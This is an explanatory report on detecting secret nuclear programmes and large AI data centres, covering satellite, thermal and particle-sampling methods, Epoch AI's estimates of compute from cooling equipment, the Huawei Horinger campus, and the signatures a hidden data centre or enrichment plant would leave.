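In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for an underground test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington in early August, American images supported the finding, and South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. Analysts were right about the purpose of the shafts, but the images could not show that South Africa still lacked enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb and, by its engineers' later account, had planned a rehearsal without a nuclear explosion. When South Africa reopened a shaft in the late 1980s, engineers first built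 a shed over it, which blocked the view from above.

In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokhran site in Rajasthan. American diplomats confronted Indian officials, and India did not go ahead with the test. India also learned from the protest which signs the Americans looked for. When its engineers prepared to test in 1998, they did much of the work at night and put vehicles back in the same places before morning, so that successive images would show no change. They also hid cables and excavated sand, timed the work around satellite passes, and had scientists wear army uniforms.

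The CIA gave no warning before India's nuclear tests of 11 May. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that American agencies had too few people examining images and had wrongly assumed that India's new government would not keep its election promise to build nuclear weapons.

Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, that closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Its shape would have been recognizable from above, so Syria hid it inside a plain, box-like building. Buried pipes brought cooling water from the river, so the reactor needed no cooling tower. The site also lacked the conspicuous power lines and heavy security that had helped analysts interpret Lanzhou and Baotou. American analysts had noticed the building but could not work out what it was for.

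In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in Syria that showed a reactor under construction, and it bombed the site that September. Once analysts knew what the building was, they could match the pipes and pump house in satellite images to the reactor and date its construction from older images. Satellite images also showed that Syria quickly cleared the ruins and put up a new building in their place. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Iran hid its enrichment halls at Natanz and Fordow underground, where satellites can't see them even if they aren't disguised.

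### Civilian analysts and newer sensors

Civilians found China's new missile silos in 2021 with the help of commercial images. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) describes how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen began with a short video from Chinese state television. He matched its scenery to satellite images and located a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers, where builders were working on silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts. The domes protected the silos from desert weather and hid them from satellites, but gave analysts a distinctive shape to search for. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had found three more fields with room for 320 silos.

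US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries. Korda thinks they show an exponential increase in China's arsenal, but a count of silos shows only how many missiles they could hold. In late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded missiles into somewhat more than 100 of the silos.

According to Korda, several companies now offer images at a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, and others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimeters. The second claim seems overstated, since Planet, the company best known for daily global coverage, has long provided it at about 3 meters. To save money, Krawec recommends checking free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over each site every five days, and buying sharper images only where something has changed.

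Radar satellites work at night and through clouds because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes. By comparing the echoes from two passes along the same path, analysts can detect very small changes in the ground. The comparison can show that heavy vehicles or builders have recently disturbed a road to a facility, where an ordinary photograph might show only the road. It would make night work like India's harder to hide, even if every truck returned to its parking place.

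Thermal sensors can indicate whether a plant is running. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment with HotSat-1, which a British company launched in 2023 as the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite. The researchers combined its images with ordinary photographs and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. HotSat-1 failed six months after launch.

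Satellites also take far more images than analysts can examine. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that commercial satellites were photographing millions of square kilometers a day at high resolution, while one analyst could review about 100 square kilometers a day. Software can pick out ships, aircraft and railcars, but the Stanford researchers knew of no automatic way to determine from images whether a site was making nuclear weapons.

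## Satellite images of AI data centers

Analysts can often learn more from the outside of a large AI data center than from that of a nuclear plant. The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so analysts can estimate the chips' power draw by counting the cooling machines, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building. If they also know which chips are inside, they can estimate the AI compute.

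Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has used this method to build a public database of AI data centers. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power that servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a procedure with roughly six steps:

1. Find the halls. News reports, company announcements or building permits usually narrow the search to a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked there for freshly cleared land and matched the new buildings to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.
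2. Check that they are data centers. A warehouse can have the same shape, but it won't have rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.
3. Count the cooling units and their fans, and measure the fans. This takes images with pixels of 30 cm or less.
4. Convert the count into heat removed, using a statistical model that Epoch built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
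5. Infer the IT power. It is slightly lower than the cooling capacity, because the cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies.
6. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e).

As formulas, the last three steps are:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

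number of chips = IT power / (rated power of one chip × server and network overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second of one chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last divisor is the speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for server and network overhead. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts, and 100 megawatts of IT power would supply about 57,000 such chips.

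At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the 211.7 megawatts calculated from a permit document that states how much water the towers can handle.

Most estimates are less exact. The specifications imply that the real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch could check the model against another figure, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch tuned the model partly on those same figures, so the model may be less accurate at new sites. Epoch's own analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

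Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first took the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts knew this was too much for a building of that size, and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. A mistake that produced a believable number would be harder to catch. The method also fails at Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

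Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land for its three zones in October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the West and South zones later gained enough cooling capacity to suggest AI work, but the North zone did not. Epoch AI therefore counts only buildings in those two zones in its estimate of AI compute.

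A finished building can stand empty for months, so the analysts look for signs that its cooling is running. Satellite cameras typically record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Warm, damp air from a cooling tower can also condense into visible vapor.

An image from 5 March 2026 shows vapor over some of Building 1's towers. Building 4 also had its towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

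| Building | Main evidence that it is running | Date | Campus IT power (MW) | Campus H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Fan motion | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Fan motion, parked cars | May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 |
| 5 (South) | Fan motion | August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 (West) | Forecast from a local government notice | December 2026 | 216 | 104,000 |
| 6 (South) | Forecast from earlier building times | February 2028 | 351 | 141,000 |

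The date for each of the first three buildings comes from an image in which it appeared to be running, so it may have started weeks earlier. Fan motion is a better sign of operation than vapor, which depends on the weather, or cars, which show only that people are at the site.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts of IT power. It condenses a longer report that Epoch had published a few days earlier, on 6 November 2026. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the report, the figure covers four densely cooled buildings, three of them in operation. Epoch checked it against the capacity of the substation, which can deliver 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, which can supply 230.

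The 170 megawatts in the database is lower because it leaves out Building 2, which was not yet running, and allows for empty racks. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger development area. This reduces the 286 megawatts for all four buildings to about 217, almost exactly the database's forecast. The 76 percent is a regional average that nobody can check from satellite images. If the three running buildings were full, they would draw about 224 megawatts instead of 170.

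To get from power to compute, Epoch inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the campus holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. A 910C is about 76 percent as fast as an H100 (this matches the rack figure only by coincidence), so the 910Cs supply about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to roughly 81,000.

If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure is between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100e. A wrong guess about the chips could cause a larger error. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in the database, has 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 megawatts, or about 1,180 per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger. If Huawei's halls secretly held chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, and the cooling equipment could look the same.

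Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarizes the November report as showing that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. With the database's current figure for Colossus 2, the share is 5.5 percent. No plausible error in the cooling count could close a gap this wide. The comparison is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because Horinger is not the country's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e and describes its chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

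### Company claims at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies and public bodies said about them. The first is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so work had begun, as Khazna said.

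On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and on 22 August part of the foundation at the eastern end was still bare. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the August image hardly fits any ordinary meaning of the phrase. The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. In the April announcement it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

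The second site is Colossus, the older of Elon Musk's two AI data centers in Memphis, which his company xAI built to hold about 200,000 chips. Using its cooling method, Epoch estimated the site's total power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The range includes the published figure of 300 megawatts, but the top is 2.5 times the bottom. An observer could conclude that Colossus was one of the world's largest AI sites at the time, but could not tell whether it had doubled its chips.

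The Federation's analyst got a closer estimate from the substations. In 2024 the local utility had published an annotated image that labeled one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the second, so the analyst assigned it 150 megawatts too. The utility's figures later confirmed a total of 300. This method worked because the utility had published a labeled example for comparison, which a secret site would not provide.

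Images also revealed extra gas turbines that xAI had not publicized. According to the Federation, the company had permits for 15 turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch estimates the world total from chip sales. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44 percent in September 2026.

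The rapid rise suggests that many sites were missing because nobody at Epoch had looked at them yet. But the figure doesn't measure how well the method would find a site that its owner wanted to hide. Most of the data centers in the database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits for backup generators. Epoch has far fewer documents for other countries. Images can also be harder to interpret in China, where substations are often inside ordinary-looking buildings.

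Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their reason is that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. The Federation responds in its report that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

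Epoch's later work answers the objection about power fairly well, at least for sites with visible cooling, but not the objection about chips, because at Horinger the chip type came from company information and sales estimates. Images also don't show how heavily the chips are used. Average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The Federation's report also concedes that analysts may not be able to find even very large data centers without already knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too generic.

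### Hiding a data center

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from MIRI, estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, so a government hiding 100,000 of them would need about 120 megawatts. The table lists five ways to hide that many chips. It is based mostly on the equipment's physical requirements, because there is no public record of secret data centers.

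| Way of hiding | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Underground halls | Visible buildings and most cooling units | Excavated rock, heat at vents or water outlets, power lines, equipment orders |
| A converted factory | Land clearing, new buildings, new power lines | Added cooling, heat, a change in truck traffic, equipment orders |
| Its own power plant | The grid connection and the utility's records | The plant, its fuel supply and its own heat, equipment orders |
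| Many sites below 100 megawatts | One conspicuous campus | Smaller amounts of heat and construction in many places, the same total of equipment orders |
| Training spread over distant sites | The need to put all the chips in one place | Data traffic between the sites, the same total of power and equipment orders |

Heat is the hardest of these signatures to remove. SatVu, which operated the HotSat-1 thermal satellite, promotes thermal images as a way to see a data center start up before its owner announces it, according to the space-industry publication Payload. SatVu's example was a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, which can look as hot as an AI site. In March 2026, the company launched a replacement satellite with 3.5-meter resolution, which should be enough to see a warm roof or a bank of chillers.

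A data center gives off as much heat underground as it does on the surface. Centrifuges give off little heat, so an underground enrichment plant needs only small vents. A 120-megawatt data center would have to blow out about 6,600 cubic meters of air a second if the air warmed by 15 degrees Celsius. Water carries far more heat by volume, so about 2.9 cubic meters a second would be enough if it warmed by 10 degrees. Buried pipes could take the water to a river, as they did at Syria's reactor. A river that carries 300 cubic meters a second would warm by only 0.1 degrees after mixing, though a thermal satellite might still detect a warm patch at the outlet.

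The digging would be visible too, unless the government used an existing mine or tunnel. With 32 chips in a rack and 3 square meters of floor for each rack, the halls would cover a little over 9,000 square meters. Digging them 5 meters high would mean removing nearly 50,000 cubic meters of rock, about 40 percent more than for the cavity that could hide a 1-kiloton nuclear test. Generators, pumps and transformers would need additional space.

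A converted factory is probably the better disguise. xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory, which helped it start quickly. An aluminum smelter would suit a hidden data center because even a fairly small one can draw 120 megawatts day and night. It already has the power lines, and its roof would have appeared hot in satellite images for years, so a hot roof would not look new. But the smelter's deliveries of ore products and shipments of metal would stop unless the owner faked them, and chips need cooling equipment that a smelter doesn't have. An analyst with older images of the site could spot these changes, but would first need a reason to look at that factory.

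A private power plant takes the data center off the grid but adds to the heat. A gas plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would release another 180 megawatts of heat to supply 120 megawatts of power. Owners can build the plant some distance from the data center, as xAI did when it placed turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, but they still need a power line between them. MIRI's report mentions naval reactors as another possible source, since many produce tens of megawatts or more. Their fuel supply would be easier to hide than a gas pipeline.

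Wind power avoids the exhaust heat but takes up far more land. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia. Its developer, Envision, plans to get over 60 percent of the power for the first two phases from its own wind farms. The campus cools its servers with a shared water loop and has no conventional chiller plant. An analyst would therefore not find some of the equipment that Epoch's method normally counts, even though Envision is not hiding anything.

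Splitting the chips among small sites removes more of the evidence than any of these disguises does. A 6-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes and can fit into an existing office or industrial building. Twenty such sites would be enough for the 100,000 H100s. Epoch acknowledges that its database could be missing a significant amount of compute at sites below 100 megawatts.

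The chips at the 20 sites would then have to train one model together. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers with fast links between them, and researchers have found ways for distant groups of chips to exchange data less often. The penalty for splitting up training at full scale is unknown, but MIRI's report suggests that a state determined to break an agreement could afford a 30 percent increase in cost. An intelligence service might notice the heavy traffic on the links between sites even if it couldn't decrypt it. Sites that only run finished models or small experiments wouldn't need such links.

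All these methods become harder to use as a project grows. A project with 100,000 H100s is modest by the standards of late 2026, with about one-fifteenth of the compute of Colossus 2. A government using 6-megawatt sites would need about 200 of them to match Colossus 2's power, each with its own staff, transformers and cooling. It could plausibly hide a project that is far behind the leaders, but hiding one that competes with them would be much harder.

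Training a model to a given ability also becomes easier to hide over time. MIRI's report cites estimates that each year chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three. If both trends continued, a training run that needed 120 megawatts could be matched with 25 megawatts a year later and about 5 the year after that, which a single small site could supply. Satellites could still track the largest projects, which keep growing, but would miss projects that repeat what the leaders did two years earlier. MIRI's report therefore recommends monitoring the construction of data centers but relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward.

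## Finding enrichment plants, from Iraq to Iran

Uranium enrichment became much easier to hide decades ago, and MIRI's report predicts the same for AI training. In the Second World War, the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under a single roof and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fit in a high-school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives both descriptions in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), in a passage quoted by *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Kemp's paper argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help.

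### Power and heat

The effort of enriching uranium has its own measure, the separative work unit (SWU). Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant makes 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.32 percent uranium-235 in the waste.

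1. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the plant needs 5,605 kg of feed and leaves 5,580 kg of waste.
2. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.705 for the waste and 4.856 for the feed.
3. The work is 25 × 1.758 + 5,580 × 5.705 − 5,605 × 4.856, or about 4,660 SWU.

A state with plenty of uranium but few machines can save enrichment work by discarding more uranium-235. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) gives a requirement of 3,500 SWU for the same 25 kg if the state can feed in 20,000 kg of uranium, and 7,000 SWU if it has only 3,700 kg. A significant quantity is slightly more than 25 kg of this material, so 5,000 SWU is a fair round number for one bomb.

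According to *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001), diffusion plants use about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, and centrifuge plants use about a tenth as much. Modern centrifuges use even less.

| Process | Electricity per SWU | Average power for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 1.4 MW |
| Centrifuges, by Bernstein's estimate | about 240 kWh | 140 kW |
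| Modern centrifuges | under about 100 kWh | under 60 kW |

Sixty kilowatts would run about 34 1,000-watt AI chips, or roughly one rack. Colossus 2 can draw more than 20,000 times as much. The power use and heat of a centrifuge plant would therefore be far easier to hide than those of a leading AI project.

The table understates the difference between diffusion and centrifuge enrichment, because nobody could build an efficient diffusion plant that small. One diffusion stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.004, so the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages when it made weapon-grade uranium. A centrifuge stage raises the ratio by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 stages are enough.

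A thermal camera's ability to detect a plant depends as much on heat per square meter as on total heat. Wood and colleagues give 10,000 watts per square meter for a diffusion plant and 160 for a centrifuge plant, the latter being about the same as a restaurant or canteen. The hypothetical 120-megawatt AI site, with 9,000 square meters of halls, would produce around 13,000 watts per square meter, so by this measure AI data centers resemble the diffusion plants of the 1940s.

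Those older plants did show up in thermal images from satellites. Bernstein examined two images of Portsmouth from Landsat 5, whose thermal pixels were 120 meters wide, and the three main buildings stood out from the land around them even on a windy day in February. By the time of the later image, operators had shut down most of the stages in one building, and its roof looked cooler than the other two. Bernstein thought the data too uncertain to show that such partial shutdowns are generally detectable. He also noted that no thermal image could show whether operators had rearranged the stages inside a building, for example to make weapon-grade uranium. Sharper thermal cameras would help with diffusion plants, but a centrifuge plant's roof is hardly warmer than an ordinary factory's.

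### Leaks of uranium gas

Both methods enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6). When it escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) soon reacts with soil, walls or trees. The other product, uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), forms a fine dust that can drift for days. It comes only from uranium processing, so it is much better evidence than uranium alone, which is found in ordinary rock and dust.

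Centrifuges leak very little of the gas, though, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a crack mainly lets air in. Wood and colleagues concluded that the leaks are undetectable beyond a few kilometers, so looking for them doesn't help find a plant whose location is unknown.

In a 2008 paper, Kemp therefore proposed looking for the conversion plant that makes the gas, because its pipes run above atmospheric pressure. He took the leak rate of an American plant from the 1960s, scaled it to a plant supplying one bomb a year, and modeled how the uranyl fluoride dust would spread from an airport in Texas. At 200 to 300 km, it would make up about a billionth of the dust in city air. Laboratories can detect some substances at that level, but Kemp couldn't name a method that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride.

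Two years later he published measured leak rates, which were much lower, in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010). The last column applies them to a one-bomb program that converts 12.5 tonnes of uranium and does 5,000 SWU of enrichment a year.

| Plant | Uranium released | Release for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s American conversion plant | 240 g per tonne | 3,000 g |
| Metropolis, United States (conversion) | 16 g per tonne | 200 g |
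| Port Hope, Canada (conversion) | 3.7 g per tonne | 46 g |
| Pierrelatte, France (last conversion step only) | 0.11 g per tonne | 1.4 g |
| Capenhurst, Britain (centrifuges) | 0.015 g per 1,000 SWU | 0.08 g |

Even Metropolis, which Kemp calls "notoriously leaky", released only about one-fifteenth of what he had first assumed. At that rate, there would be too little dust 200 to 300 km away to detect, even with the best sensitivity he had hoped for. These are commercial plants, many with good filters, so a secret plant built in a hurry might leak more. But its owner could also install filters, and a standard high-efficiency filter removes at least 99.97 percent of particles of the size that is hardest to capture.

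Kemp has not given up on the idea. In MIT News' *Explained*, he imagines cheap, solar-powered boxes spread around a country, each with a small fan and a sensor for uranyl fluoride. Weather data could trace a detection back to a few city blocks, where inspectors could ask for access. No existing sensor was sensitive enough. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust system of this kind, and concluded that countermeasures are so simple that long-term verification needs other methods.

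### Iraq's electromagnets

Iraq's main enrichment program produced many signs, but foreign analysts were not looking for them. Its engineers built calutrons, machines first used in the wartime American bomb project. A calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had stopped enriching uranium with calutrons soon after the war because they used so much electricity, and it had published many of the details.

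IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad, during the 1980s and accounted for all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Satellites photographed Tarmiya, the main production site, but its power cable was buried and it had no fence, so analysts had little reason to suspect enrichment. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20.

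The first physical clue was reportedly traces of enriched uranium that American laboratories found on the clothes of foreign hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha in 1990. After the war a defector described the calutrons. In late June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks hauling the equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the program in July, and samples from its buildings confirmed the enrichment.

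Iraq had separated less than a bomb's worth of material by then, but it had hidden a large industrial program from both satellites and regular inspections. The IAEA also saw from the inspectors' samples how much it could learn from dust, and it began taking samples routinely in the mid-1990s.

### Natanz and particle analysis

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, south of Tehran. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. According to Wood and colleagues, Iran had by then run its enrichment program in secret for more than 15 years, since a foreign supplier provided the first blueprints and parts in 1987.

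Inspectors who visited Natanz that year took swipe samples, which work as follows:

1. An inspector in clean gloves wipes a surface, such as a pipe, a ledge or an air duct, with a small cotton cloth and seals the cloth in two bags.
2. A laboratory removes the particles from the cloth and spreads them over a small disc.
3. An instrument fires a beam of ions at the particles, which knocks atoms loose, and sorts those atoms by mass.
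4. Analysts compare the amounts of the different uranium isotopes in each particle.

A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across contains several billion uranium atoms, enough to measure its enrichment. Measuring particles one at a time matters because an average can hide the evidence. If a cloth holds 1,000 equal particles of natural uranium and one of the same size at 60 percent enrichment, the average is 0.78 percent, which looks almost natural, but measuring each particle separately reveals the enriched one.

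Enrichment plants produce these particles during routine work. Kemp found that much of the uranium released at Capenhurst escaped when workers connected and disconnected gas cylinders, and that about half of the newest plant's emissions came from taking vacuum pumps apart for cleaning. Workers then carry the dust on gloves, shoes and tools, and removing all of it is very hard. Iran refused to allow sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until it had renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there.

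Iran said it had never made highly enriched uranium, and that the particles at Natanz and Kalaye must have arrived on imported equipment. It had bought centrifuge parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who had copied European designs. Iran's explanation could be true, because Pakistan had used such machines to make uranium for bombs. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA compare samples from Pakistani components with the particles found in Iran, and the results broadly supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles.

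The particles probably did not come from bomb material made in Iran, but they helped undermine Iran's other claims. Iran had denied testing centrifuges with uranium, but in 2003 it admitted to tests in 1999 and 2002 that it should have reported. A particle can show how far somebody enriched uranium, but usually not who did it or when. To establish that, inspectors need samples for comparison and records of where the equipment came from.

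### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence services had been following the site for some time, and Iran probably wrote the letter because it had found out that they knew about the plant.

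Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow. At roughly 1 SWU a year each, they would have needed decades to produce one year's fuel for a large power reactor. But making highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel takes only about a quarter of the work needed to make it from natural uranium. Starting with reactor fuel, Fordow could have made enough for one bomb in about five months.

Wood and colleagues explain that a plant making reactor fuel can switch to making highly enriched uranium within days. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so operators can flush out a stage in under an hour and feed reactor fuel back into the same machines. Inspectors therefore have to visit even a known plant often. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues judged in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* that the IAEA's methods at such plants needed improvement to detect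 undeclared production with adequate probability, partly because many instruments worked only while an inspector was present.

Frequent visits helped inspectors detect a change at Fordow in January 2023, when they arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples then revealed uranium particles enriched to almost 84 percent, although Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran attributed the particles to an unintended fluctuation while it was changing the plant's settings. The IAEA later accepted that its information was not inconsistent with this explanation, and it never reported a stock of uranium at that level. The particles showed that the centrifuges had briefly come close to producing weapon-grade uranium, but not that Iran had intended this.

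### What the Additional Protocol adds

The basic safeguards agreement covers nuclear material. A centrifuge factory contains none, so a state could build thousands of centrifuges without reporting them. The Additional Protocol closes much of this gap.

| | Basic agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, enrichment research without nuclear material, centrifuge manufacture, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialized equipment |
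| Where inspectors go | Mostly agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on nuclear sites, and other places if the agency has questions about the declaration |
| Notice for the additional visits | Does not apply | Usually 24 hours, or as little as two for a building on a site they are already inspecting |
| Swipe samples | At declared plants | Also at the other places they visit |

The protocol allows air sampling across a whole region, but only after the IAEA's governing board approves the method. The protocol doesn't let inspectors search at random, so they still need information pointing to a particular building.

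Iran followed the protocol voluntarily from late 2003 to early 2006, and again from 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Kemp told MIT News that inspectors had used these rights to make at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared program. In 2019 they took samples at a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district and found processed uranium, although Iran had already emptied the building. After Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, so it doesn't know how many Iran may have stored.

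Kemp also argued that the most powerful insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence, not from inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in November 2026 that inspectors provide better and more credible information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). Kemp's claim fits the discovery of Natanz and Fordow, which outsiders exposed before any inspector had been there. Grossi's claim fits the monitoring that followed, because only people inside the plants could weigh Iran's uranium or collect the particles enriched to 84 percent.

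### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

Measured by enrichment work, this material is also close to weapon grade. Enriching enough of it from 60 to 90 percent for one bomb takes about 60 SWU if the plant leaves 20 percent enriched uranium as waste. That is little more than 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A hidden plant with a capacity of 500 SWU a year could do this in six or seven weeks and would draw about 6 kW.

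On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, a city in central Iran. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in, and within 12 days the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, but that autumn it let them into some undamaged ones, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran.

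In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the damaged sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of the location and amount of material. If inspectors can't check their seals and cameras for months, their old measurements show only what Iran had on the day of the last visit. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report on the material after an event such as an attack, but Iran had not provided one.

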